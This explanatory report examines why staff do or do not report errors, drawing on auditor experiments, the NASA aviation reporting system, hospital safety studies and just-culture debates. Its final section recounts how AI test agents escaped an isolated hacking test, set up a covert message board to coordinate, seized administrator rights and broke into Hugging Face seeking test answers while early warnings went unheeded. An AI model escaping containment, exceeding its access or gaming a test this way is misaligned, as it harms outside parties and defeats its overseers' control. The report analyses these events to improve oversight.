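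Salterio thinks regulators have made matters worse. Around 2009, inspectors in North America noticed that audits were not improving and began looking for causes in how firms were run. One of their first remedies was to require firms to hold people accountable and punish them for mistakes. Salterio objects that this assumes auditors choose to do poor work, when tiredness, time pressure and complicated standards also cause errors. He also says research has found that people in blame climates make just as many mistakes and hide them better, but he does not name the research. The German experiment cannot settle this because it measured people's willingness to report errors, not how many they made.

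The interviewed auditors also made little distinction between errors and violations. They expected sanctions and bad publicity for breaking a standard, whether or not the breach was deliberate. If a firm plans to punish only deliberate violations but its employees don't know this, they will still behave as if c were high.

Fear may also be part of the job. The Smith School of Business recounts that researchers observing audit teams saw people bite their nails, sweat and take pills for stomach ache. The auditors relaxed only at the end of an audit. They mainly feared "getting it wrong", and not necessarily their superiors.

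### Fear of looking incompetent

Someone can be sure of escaping punishment and still not want colleagues to know about a mistake. Gold and colleagues used this to explain why they expected an office's error climate to matter less for the reporting of conceptual errors. A reviewer can attribute a wrong calculation to time pressure, since anybody could make one, but a conceptual error, such as leaving out a required step, suggests that the auditor doesn't understand the work. The auditor may therefore worry about what a superior will think, even in an office that is open about errors.

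An unplanned analysis in the 2014 version by Gold and colleagues offers some evidence that concern about the impression one makes is an obstacle to reporting conceptual errors. The evidence is tentative because the pilot and the 2013 study both found that climate had a larger effect on conceptual errors.

Fear of losing colleagues' respect is harder for a manager to deal with than fear of punishment. A manager can keep a promise to leave an error out of someone's annual evaluation, but nobody can guarantee that colleagues will think as highly of that person as before.

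### Reluctance to report someone else's error

Someone who reports a colleague's error may not fear punishment, but may worry about getting the colleague into trouble or being seen as a telltale. Both worries are greater where the organization punishes errors, which would explain why climate had its clearest effect on the reporting of Andreas Meyer's mistakes.

*The Impact of Client Error-Management Climate* (Perreault, Wainberg and Luippold, 2017) shows in an experiment that the expected reaction to an error can also affect reporting by outsiders. The participants were external auditors, who check the accounts of a company they don't work for. When that company punished its employees for errors, the auditors indicated that errors by those employees were less likely to be reported. A good personal relationship between the auditor and the employee also made reporting less likely, and it strengthened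 the effect of the punitive climate. Sympathy for the employee explains the result more naturally than fear for one's own career, because the client's managers have no power over an external auditor's promotion. The auditors may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the client.

Disagreeable people can discourage reports too. The University of Florida (2025) describes research in which young auditors noticed when a client was uncooperative and found it suspicious, but felt anxious about following up. In an experiment, client managers who were deliberately misreporting figures were more likely to be uncooperative, and they correctly expected this to deter auditors.

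### The belief that nothing will change

Some people stay silent because they think a report would be pointless. In the model, b is zero for them. In the third case in the table, where the reaction is mild and the error is unlikely to come out, this lowers the left side of the inequality from 1.4 to 0.4. That is less than c, which is 1, so they stay silent even though the company has made reporting fairly safe.

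None of the auditor experiments tested this motive, but the Dutch interviews hint at how such a belief could arise. One partner described fellow partners who take an error away from their team and handle it alone. They may do this out of a sense of responsibility, but the team sees only that the problem has disappeared, concludes that the partner has "tucked it away", and remembers it for a long time. Firms also paid little attention to errors that had not affected the final audit opinion. An auditor who had reported a few of these and heard nothing might reasonably stop reporting them.

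People also differ in how much they care about the good a report could do. *It Goes Without Saying*, a study of auditors, used an experiment and a survey to show that those with more intrinsic motivation, meaning they value the work for its own sake, tend to be more willing to speak up about significant issues. This suggests that b depends partly on whom a firm hires, as well as on what it does with reports.

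### What may apply to AI companies

All of these studies are about auditors, so anything they suggest about AI staff is inference. The finding most likely to carry over is that a blame climate discourages people from reporting colleagues' errors. Engineers often reuse or inspect tests that somebody else set up, much like an auditor tidying a file. If they know a report will get a teammate into trouble, they may fix the test without reporting the error. A blame climate should matter less for reports of strange model behaviour, because making one doesn't involve accusing anyone.

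In AI work, typing a wrong setting roughly resembles a mechanical error, while choosing a test that cannot detect the danger it is meant to catch resembles a conceptual one. Staff may be more embarrassed by conceptual errors, and a promise not to punish them might not be enough to get them to report one. This is little more than a guess, because the auditor studies conflict on conceptual errors.

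AI developers may be unusually able to discover unreported errors, because they can search the transcripts of what their models did. If employees know that these searches are routine, hiding a badly configured test becomes riskier and reporting it more attractive, even where the organization responds harshly to errors. The searches would be less useful for finding errors that leave no trace in a transcript, such as a decision not to run a test.

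AI staff are probably not as willing to report errors as the participants in the German experiment were. Regulation requires auditors to raise significant issues with the people leading an audit, and the participants could compare the error with a threshold in euros. AI staff usually have no such figure for deciding whether a model's odd behaviour is serious enough to mention. Even auditors, who have detailed standards, complained to Gold and colleagues that the rules kept changing and that they could not always tell what counted as an error.

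Seniority could make people more or less willing to report. The German participants were mostly beginners, and the Dutch interviews suggest that junior auditors are less afraid of making errors than their superiors, probably because everyone expects them to be learning. A senior researcher who discovers a flaw in a model's safety tests may have more reputation to lose, but a researcher whom several companies would like to hire has less reason to fear a reprimand.

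## What aviation and medicine learned from protecting people who report

Aviation and medicine have records of what people did about real errors, whereas the auditors in the experiments said what they would do about an imaginary one. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes under official protection since the 1970s, and hospitals have long collected error reports and asked staff how managers respond to them. Few of these programmes had a comparison group, so it is easier to say how protection works than how much difference it makes.

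### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

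The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it had agreed to let NASA receive and analyse the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognized that people would hesitate to confess to an agency with those powers, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. NASA, which has no such powers, opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

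The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the rules, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to a report:

1. **Filing.** Anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The reporter describes an unsafe event or condition online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
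2. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay on.
3. **Warning.** If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, after taking out identifying details.
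4. **Clarifying.** An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions.
5. **Removing names.** NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter, without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
6. **Publishing.** NASA puts selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The first covers the report itself: the FAA will not ask NASA who wrote it or use it to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The second covers the event. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

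- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she noticed it or should have.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and does not know whether anyone noticed. Filing a report takes about half an hour and gives the FAA no evidence. If the FAA finds out anyway, the pilot can use the returned strip to avoid a suspension. So the more pilots fear getting caught, the more they have to gain from reporting. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

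In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people who report themselves still pay a small penalty, which preserves their incentive to take care. ASRS imposes no penalty, but its five-year condition also gives pilots some incentive to take care. A pilot whom the FAA catches once can keep the licence, but the finding of a violation rules out a waiver for another violation within five years. Pilots also have a stronger reason than any fine to avoid errors, since their own safety is at risk.

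The programme averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. More than half of those February reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 260 came from mechanics.

Most ASRS reports now reach NASA through airlines rather than directly from the people who wrote them. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that ASRS will receive 126,000 reports a year and that airlines will forward 107,100 of these, about 85%, from their own reporting systems. The employees who wrote those reports have therefore told their airline as well as NASA. Being able to report independently to NASA matters most to people without a company system, such as private pilots and staff of small companies, and to employees who don't trust theirs.

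### Why the number of reports does not measure safety

Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, as airlines flew far less during the pandemic. The drop is not evidence that flying became safer, and by 2023 the total was back to 106,087. Dividing reports by the number of flights would correct for changes in traffic, but a lower rate could still mean either that pilots had become more careful or that they had become less willing to report.

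The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends. Some groups of staff know the system better than others or have more reason to use it, and people are more likely to report events that seem serious. Some people also file mainly to protect themselves, though the FAA thinks this has become less common. Reports may also be inaccurate. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. In *ASRS Database Online*, NASA warns users that it does not verify reports.

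Safety programmes can still treat fewer reports as good news. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, on a similar programme for charter flights, called a fall in reports an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but promised to check that "Reporting Fatigue" was not the cause. The foundation's more cautious *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) says the data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet show how much it has changed.

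Finding hazards places far fewer demands on the data. A single report can reveal that a chart is wrong, even if many other pilots noticed and said nothing. In 2023, for instance, a report led the FAA to discover that pilots and controllers near Chicago had charts showing different directions for the same holding pattern. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that crews could miss in bad weather. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts about hazards like these in 50 years, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

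NASA acknowledges that nobody knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same 50 years, and we can't observe how American aviation would have fared without the system. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly favourable, but people who dislike or ignore a voluntary programme seldom comment on it. The better evidence is that people keep using it. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it, and pilots can consider that record when deciding whether to trust the promise of confidentiality.

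### Edmondson's study of drug errors

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a team studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. The results showed the opposite, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients and errors that could have. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, Edmondson sent a questionnaire to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied, and compared each unit's average answers with its error rate.

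| What staff rated | Correlation with detected errors |
|---|---|
| The unit's performance | 0.76 |
| Nurse manager's coaching | 0.74 |
| Nurse manager's direction of the work | 0.74 |
| Relationships within the unit | 0.74 |
| Willingness to report errors | 0.55 (not significant) |
| Mistakes are not held against you | 0.44 (not significant) |

Better-led units appeared to make more mistakes. The relationship remained when Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, in case better-led units got the sickest ones. She concluded that the investigators could count only the errors they detected, and that staff in well-led units were more willing to reveal errors.

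Two findings support this. Edmondson separated errors by how investigators had learned of them. Those known only from voluntary reports correlated strongly with ratings of the manager (0.79 for coaching and 0.76 for direction). For errors that also appeared in the charts, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.41, neither significant. If the better-led units had simply made more mistakes, their charts should have contained more errors too. Harmful drug reactions that involved no error had no relationship with leadership either.

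A second researcher spent time in each unit without knowing the error rates or the survey results, and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Edmondson told Harvard Magazine in *Secret Errors Kill* that managers in more open units often wore scrubs instead of business suits and talked about their own mistakes.

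The study's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. With only eight units, chance could easily produce the gap between the correlations for voluntary reports and for charts. The questions most relevant to the explanation, about willingness to report and mistakes being held against people, were the ones that did not reach significance. Edmondson also wrote that actual and detected errors were "confounded inextricably". She could observe R in the formula for counting reports, but could not separate N from the probabilities.

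So the study cannot show whether open units make fewer errors. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that openness can reduce errors in the long run by helping people avoid one another's mistakes, and van Dyck and colleagues argue the same.

The most useful finding for a large organization may be that the climate differed so much between units of the same hospital. Even when a hospital has a single policy on errors, its units can treat nurses who make them very differently.

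### Hospital surveys and the frequency of reporting

Later research on hospitals has relied heavily on a questionnaire from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It asks staff, among other things, how their unit responds to errors and how often people report them. *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Settings* (Azyabi, Karwowski and Davahli, 2021) reviewed 66 studies with almost 1.7 million participants, and 54 of the studies used this questionnaire.

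Hospitals scored low on non-punitive response to errors and frequency of reporting, among other topics, but in most of the surveys they scored well on organizational learning. Staff can evidently believe that their hospital learns from mistakes and still expect to get in trouble for their own. Van Dyck and colleagues found something similar with their two scales in Dutch firms.

In the United States, Richter, McAlearney and Pennell used answers to the AHRQ questionnaire to compare the views of managers and other staff. Feedback about errors and organizational learning were most strongly associated with the belief that people often report errors, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting* (2015). That finding fits the idea that people stay silent when they think a report will change nothing. Some managers did not seem to realize how much their support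 mattered.

Saudi Arabia has used the same questionnaire in a national survey. *Exploring the safety reporting culture among healthcare practitioners in Saudi hospitals* (Alkahf and Alonazi, 2024) analysed answers from 145,657 staff at 392 hospitals. In the year before the survey, 48.3% had filed no reports and another 25.1% had filed one or two.

Answers about blame depended on the question. Seventy per cent gave a favourable answer when asked whether their unit focuses on learning from errors instead of blaming individuals. Only about half did when asked whether staff feel their mistakes are held against them, or whether a report feels like "the person is being written up, not the problem". People may answer the first question based on the unit's official values and the others based on their own experience. An organization that asks only the first could wrongly conclude that it has solved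 the problem of blame.

Views also varied by job. The table's second column shows the average share of favourable answers about how the unit responds to errors, and the third shows the same for how often people report mistakes that did no harm.

| Job | Response to errors | Reporting of harmless mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and safety staff | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Managers | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Pharmacists | 60.3% | 74.7% |
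| Physicians | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| Nurses | 53.0% | 64.2% |
| Paramedics | 50.8% | 60.4% |

Across all 16 job groups, the two columns had a correlation of 0.77. But both record opinions, and managers may view everything in their hospital more favorably than nurses do. The survey also asked how many reports people had filed themselves, which is a better test. Across five groups of hospitals, arranged by size, the correlation between response to errors and the share of staff who had filed at least one report was 0.69. With only five groups, this was not statistically significant (p = 0.196), although Alkahf and Alonazi treat it as support for a link. Larger hospitals scored lower on both measures, so something else about size could explain the correlation. Comparing individual hospitals or individual staff would be much more informative than comparing five averages.

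Azyabi and colleagues point out that surveys taken at a single moment cannot show that a kinder response causes more reporting. Many of the 66 studies also had low response rates. The rate was below 60% in 26 of them and unreported in seven.

A study of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals improved on this by following the teams for six months. The researchers, led by Hannes Leroy, first asked whether head nurses acted in line with what they told their staff about safety, then examined the reporting of treatment errors. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* presents the result as a benefit of consistent leadership. The delay makes the error reports less likely to have shaped the answers, but the researchers did not assign head nurses to teams, so good head nurses may have attracted good teams.

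### What happened when rules changed, and when someone checked

Controlled trials of non-punitive policies seem to be rare, probably because few organizations would agree to punish errors in half their departments for comparison. Changes in the law provide the next best evidence. In 2001 Denmark made aviation incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers, who had filed very few reports before, filed many times more in the first year.

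The increase is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it came from protecting people who reported, because the Danish law also made failing to report an offence. In terms of the engineer's choice, the law lowered the penalty for admitting an error (c) and raised the penalty for concealing one (s).

Reports of workplace injuries can be checked against medical records, since an injured worker usually needs treatment. In a study published in 2008, the organizational psychologist Tahira Probst and two colleagues used medical insurance claims to check the injury logs that 38 contractors at a large American construction site kept for the safety regulator. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the logs, compared with 47% for those with a better climate.

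This evidence is stronger than Edmondson's because the insurance claims give an estimate of N that is independent of the logs. But it compares firms that differ in many ways, and it doesn't show whether workers hid their injuries or managers failed to record them. Even the firms with better climates left almost half of injuries out of their logs, so a decent climate was far from enough to produce an accurate count.

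### Just culture

Neither ASRS nor most hospitals would protect a pilot or surgeon who came to work drunk. Just culture is a way of deciding whom to protect. David Marx developed a well-known version for aviation and medicine that divides conduct into three kinds.

| Conduct | What it means | Example in a hospital | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The person meant to do the right thing but slipped, forgot or misjudged | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials | Console the nurse and store the vials apart |
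| Risky habit | The person takes a shortcut without seeing how dangerous it is, or believes it is justified | A nurse stops scanning patients' wristbands because the scanner keeps failing | Coach the nurse and repair the scanner |
| Recklessness | The person knows that the risk is serious and unjustified, and takes it anyway | A surgeon operates while drunk | Discipline the surgeon |

Risky habits are harder to handle. A nurse who skips a wristband scan is committing a violation, because the nurse knows the rule, but threatening nurses with punishment may only teach them to skip the scan when nobody is looking. The hospital then wouldn't find out that its scanners don't work.

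The psychologist James Reason popularized a substitution test to help with such decisions. The test is to consider whether a colleague with similar training and experience, in the same situation and knowing only what the person knew at the time, would probably have done the same. If so, punishing or replacing the person will do little good, because the next one will make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI test connected to the internet because the set-up screen shows "isolated" when it is not. A manager could show the screen to a few other engineers, without telling them what went wrong, and ask whether they would start the test. If most of them would, the screen needs fixing.

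The substitution test works less well when a whole group has grown used to danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. People at NASA and its contractor had gradually come to accept signs of trouble as normal because nothing terrible had followed. A comparable colleague there might well have approved the launch too. The test would rightly suggest that blaming one person was pointless, but it would not show that the decision was sound.

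The FAA makes similar distinctions when it decides on penalties. It considers whether a violation was inadvertent or deliberate, how experienced the pilot was and whether the pilot should have foreseen the danger to others. It also considers the "attitude of the violator", which leaves a good deal to the official's opinion.

### Who judges, and what victims are owed

Sidney Dekker, a safety scholar, objects that someone has to decide whether an error was honest or reckless, because the event alone doesn't settle it. That person usually decides after the outcome has made the danger look obvious, and may have an interest in the answer. For example, a ward manager who left a shift short of nurses is badly placed to judge whether a tired nurse was reckless. Employees know this when they decide whether to report, and a promise to protect honest errors may not reassure them much if they can't predict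 how a manager will classify theirs.

Organizations can decide in advance who will judge a case and leave that person less to decide, though they cannot remove judgement entirely. ASRS does both to some extent. NASA collects the reports and has no say over penalties, while the FAA decides on penalties without seeing the reports. Records show whether a pilot filed within 10 days, but whether a violation was inadvertent is still open to argument, and a nervous pilot could reasonably worry about that.

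Managers under pressure to show that someone has been held responsible for a failure might also relabel an error as misconduct, calling an oversight reckless without changing the policy. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when a larger system fails. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The car's software had failed to recognize her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver's own conduct may have deserved scrutiny. But psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people tend to lose concentration when they watch an automated system for hours, so Uber had given the driver a job that people do poorly.

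One protection against relabelling is to let a panel that includes people from the employee's profession make the decision, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The organization could also track how often it classifies events as reckless, and whether it does so more often when the outcome was bad or the employee was junior. These measures won't help much if senior managers want someone to blame, but they make it harder to blame someone without others noticing.

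The objection on behalf of victims is more serious. When a hospital chooses not to punish a fatal mistake, the patient's family may feel that it is protecting its staff. They are owed an explanation and often compensation, and some will think justice requires a penalty.

Advocates of just culture reply that families need the truth above all, and that frightened staff are unlikely to tell it. A hospital can admit what happened, pay compensation and change its practices without dismissing the nurse. The aviation rules suggest another answer, which is to protect the report but leave the event open to investigation. The FAA can still investigate a violation it learns about from another source, and ASRS gives no protection for accidents, so most of the events it covers harmed no one.

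This leaves reports of the most serious events with the least protection. Azyabi and colleagues suggest that fear of complaints and compensation claims may be one reason why hospital staff report so few events. Hospitals cannot eliminate this fear when they ask staff to report fatal errors, because some of it comes from rights that patients ought to have. Reports of near misses are easier to protect, and organizations that start with them can learn about the same hazards while avoiding the hardest conflicts between protecting staff and respecting patients' rights.

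### Why a company cannot simply copy the system

An AI company could adopt the visible parts of these practices, such as an anonymous form and a policy against blame, in a week, but Kroll and colleagues argue that the results would probably disappoint it. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against treating safety culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They write that culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision holds depends on the organization having already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster.

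Appointing an official critic is one example. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew that the dissent was not genuine. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Similarly, in the experiments on error climate, a short message welcoming errors did not change how teams saw their culture.

*Unsafe at any AUC* bases much of its argument on disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger. Investigators who look for suppressed warnings and rushed schedules after a disaster will usually find some, but many organizations with the same faults may never have had a disaster. The paper is therefore more convincing as a list of ways safety measures can fail than as evidence of how often they fail.

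Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is not too new to learn from older industries. They point out that large technology companies already practise something close to a safety culture when they keep their websites running. In site reliability engineering, a company sets an error budget, which is the amount of failure it will tolerate, in advance. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can often overrule them, but the practice discourages this and requires a postmortem.

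This works partly because an outage costs the company money. When an AI system mainly harms people outside the company, the company has less reason to bind itself. Kroll and colleagues think regulators may have to apply the pressure, and they mention the protected reporting systems in aviation and medicine as one model.

AI work differs from flying and nursing in ways that affect how a confidential channel for AI incidents should be designed. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. The main threats to them are a bad evaluation, dismissal or a lawsuit, and a regulator's waiver would not prevent the first two. American railways may be a better model. NASA runs a Confidential Close Call Reporting System for them, which can protect against discipline by the employer as well as fines, under agreements between the rail companies and their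 regulator. AI developers would have to sign similar agreements.

Anonymity would also be harder in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and perhaps a dozen people know how a particular test was set up. ASRS faced a milder form of this problem, so it kept the make and model of aircraft out of its database until 1995. Removing the names of the company, model and test from an AI report might protect its author but make the report useless to everyone else.

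People in aviation, medicine and auditing can often compare an event with a standard, such as an assigned altitude or a prescribed dose, but AI staff usually can't. An AI developer would also have to specify which failures it wants reported, because red teams provoke failures on purpose and asking for every failure would bring in more reports than it could handle.

The lesson of Flight 514 was valuable because other airlines flew the same approach to the same airport. AI companies train different models and keep their methods private, so some failures at one company will have little relevance to another. Other failures will be widely relevant. For example, any developer could have a test environment that connects to the internet by mistake, particularly if several use the same outside partner.

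Transcripts record what AI models do, much as flight recorders do for aircraft, but the decisions of the developers' staff leave fewer traces. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools save every version of the code automatically, but the reasons for changing a requirement may exist only in scattered notes.

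## How early warnings were handled inside AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had received its first warning almost eight weeks before it stopped the tests. On 26 August, it published a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which together describe in unusual detail how news of the failure moved through the company.

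OpenAI wrote both accounts itself. Outside lawyers were involved in the response, and attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence before it wrote the accounts. OpenAI does not identify the teams or people who made the main decisions, which may protect staff from unfair blame but also makes the decisions harder to assess.

### From the first observation to the restart

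The table follows the warnings in order. "Not disclosed" means that OpenAI's two accounts do not give the answer.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they decided | Where the news stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Not disclosed | Somewhere short of the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | On-call responders | To let the test continue | Not disclosed, but those leaders were still unaware of a key fact in July |
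| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders | To repair and rebuild the compromised system | The repair went ahead, but leaders did not grasp what the agents had been doing |
| 7 July | Not disclosed | To resume the tests | Not applicable |
| 19 July | Incident responders | To stop the tests | It got through, and reached Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May, agents began using it as a message board to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone. The team may have kept the news to itself or told someone who did nothing, and these failures call for different remedies.

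On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's internal network. On-call responders traced the activity to the message board and to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, according to OpenAI's technical report. They advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the software service the day before and kept them for another eight days. It is unclear whether the responders knew the agents had these rights.

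The service crashed late on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. This time responders found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had taken control of the system. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The same day, OpenAI told the company that makes the software about the flaw. This was a quick response to a security flaw, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, and the agents made a new one on 8 July.

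By then at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the board. One was the on-call response staff, who presumably worked closely with the leaders running the July response, so the news could easily have reached them. The blog post mentions the team that saw the board in May but omits the alert of 27 June, so someone who read only the post would think only one group had known.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It has not said who approved the restart or whether anyone objected. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

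### The alert that stopped the tests

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. According to The Decoder, the company blamed an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the announcement with the agents that had taken over an internal system two weeks earlier.

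At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the software service. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realized they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

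The responders on 19 July stopped the tests within six hours, while those on 27 June let them continue. The July responders may have been more cautious, but they also had stronger evidence, because the agents were taking over more of OpenAI's systems during the investigation. The two decisions therefore don't show that attitudes at OpenAI had changed.

Hindsight may also make the earlier decisions look worse than they did at the time. The known start of the episode kept moving back as people searched for it. The Decoder, citing Reuters, dated the first escape attempts to 9 July. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the origins went back to 7 May, according to Fortune (2026). The technical report traces them to a file that agents wrote on 20 April. The responders in June did not know what to look for, as the later investigators did. OpenAI has not published how many similar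 alerts its on-call staff had handled, or how many proved harmless.

In its blog post, the company admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have" triggered one.

### Whether people were afraid to speak

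Research on error climate suggests that someone may have kept quiet for fear of the reaction, but OpenAI's report neither shows this nor rules it out. The report concentrates on technical lessons and describes no interviews with staff about why they acted as they did. Independent investigations by METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour.

Some evidence from former employees suggests that staff were not afraid to speak up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until October 2026 staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had just dismissed all three, for mishandling information according to its statement in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so they had little reason to flatter it. But they were arguing that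 its culture had recently got worse, which gave them a reason to describe the earlier culture favourably. They were also safety researchers, whose job includes raising concerns, so an on-call security engineer may have felt less free to do so.

Fear is also a less likely reason for the silence in May, because reporting an agent's odd behaviour doesn't accuse a colleague. Stopping a test is different because it interrupts colleagues' work, and anyone who does so without good reason can expect complaints.

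### No category for the event and no threshold for stopping

OpenAI's own explanation is largely about classification. The company writes that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that recognizing these behaviours may require people from several specialist teams.

The response of 5 and 6 July fits this explanation well. Security staff found a compromised system and closed the way in, as they would with any intruder. But the intruder was OpenAI's own model, and its training had rewarded it for finding ways around restrictions. Blocking one route did not change that tendency. Someone who studied model behaviour might have asked what the agents would try next, though the company has not said whether anyone with that background took part.

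A missing category explains the decision of 27 June less well, because the responders had already linked the activity to the test and to the message board. The nature of the test may have misled them, since people who run a hacking test expect hacking and could see agents probing a network as a sign that the test was working. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not explained what the on-call staff were thinking. A missing category is also a comfortable explanation for a company, because it does not require anyone to have made a bad decision.

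The evidence that OpenAI lacked a clear threshold for stopping a run is indirect but fairly strong. In late August it was still working out which behaviours require escalation and who may stop a run, which it would hardly have needed to do if its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan had made these rules clear. The on-call staff's advice that stopping was "not required" also suggests that runs continued by default unless there was a special reason to stop.

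A short calculation shows why the default matters. Let p be the probability that an alert reflects a real danger, K the cost of pausing the test, and L the cost of letting a real danger continue. Pausing is better for the company when

p × L > K, or p > K/L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 1 and L is 100. The company should then pause whenever p is above 1%. But if stopping a test unnecessarily brings the responder complaints worth 1, and wrongly letting it run brings personal consequences worth only 2 because others share the responsibility, the responder will prefer to pause only when p is above 50%. When p is between 1% and 50%, the responder would rather let the test run even though the company would want a pause.

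Nobody has shown that the on-call staff reasoned this way. But the example shows that even mild annoyance from colleagues can lead to bad decisions about stopping if nobody has agreed on a threshold beforehand.

Stopping the tests was also difficult. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took until the next day to fully block new ExploitGym runs. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity, but it later found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. The company is now building tools to halt tests by type. Until responders have such tools, stopping tests is harder than it needs to be, which gives them one more reason to wait.

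### Pressure to launch

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed. Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to keep its agents under control during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

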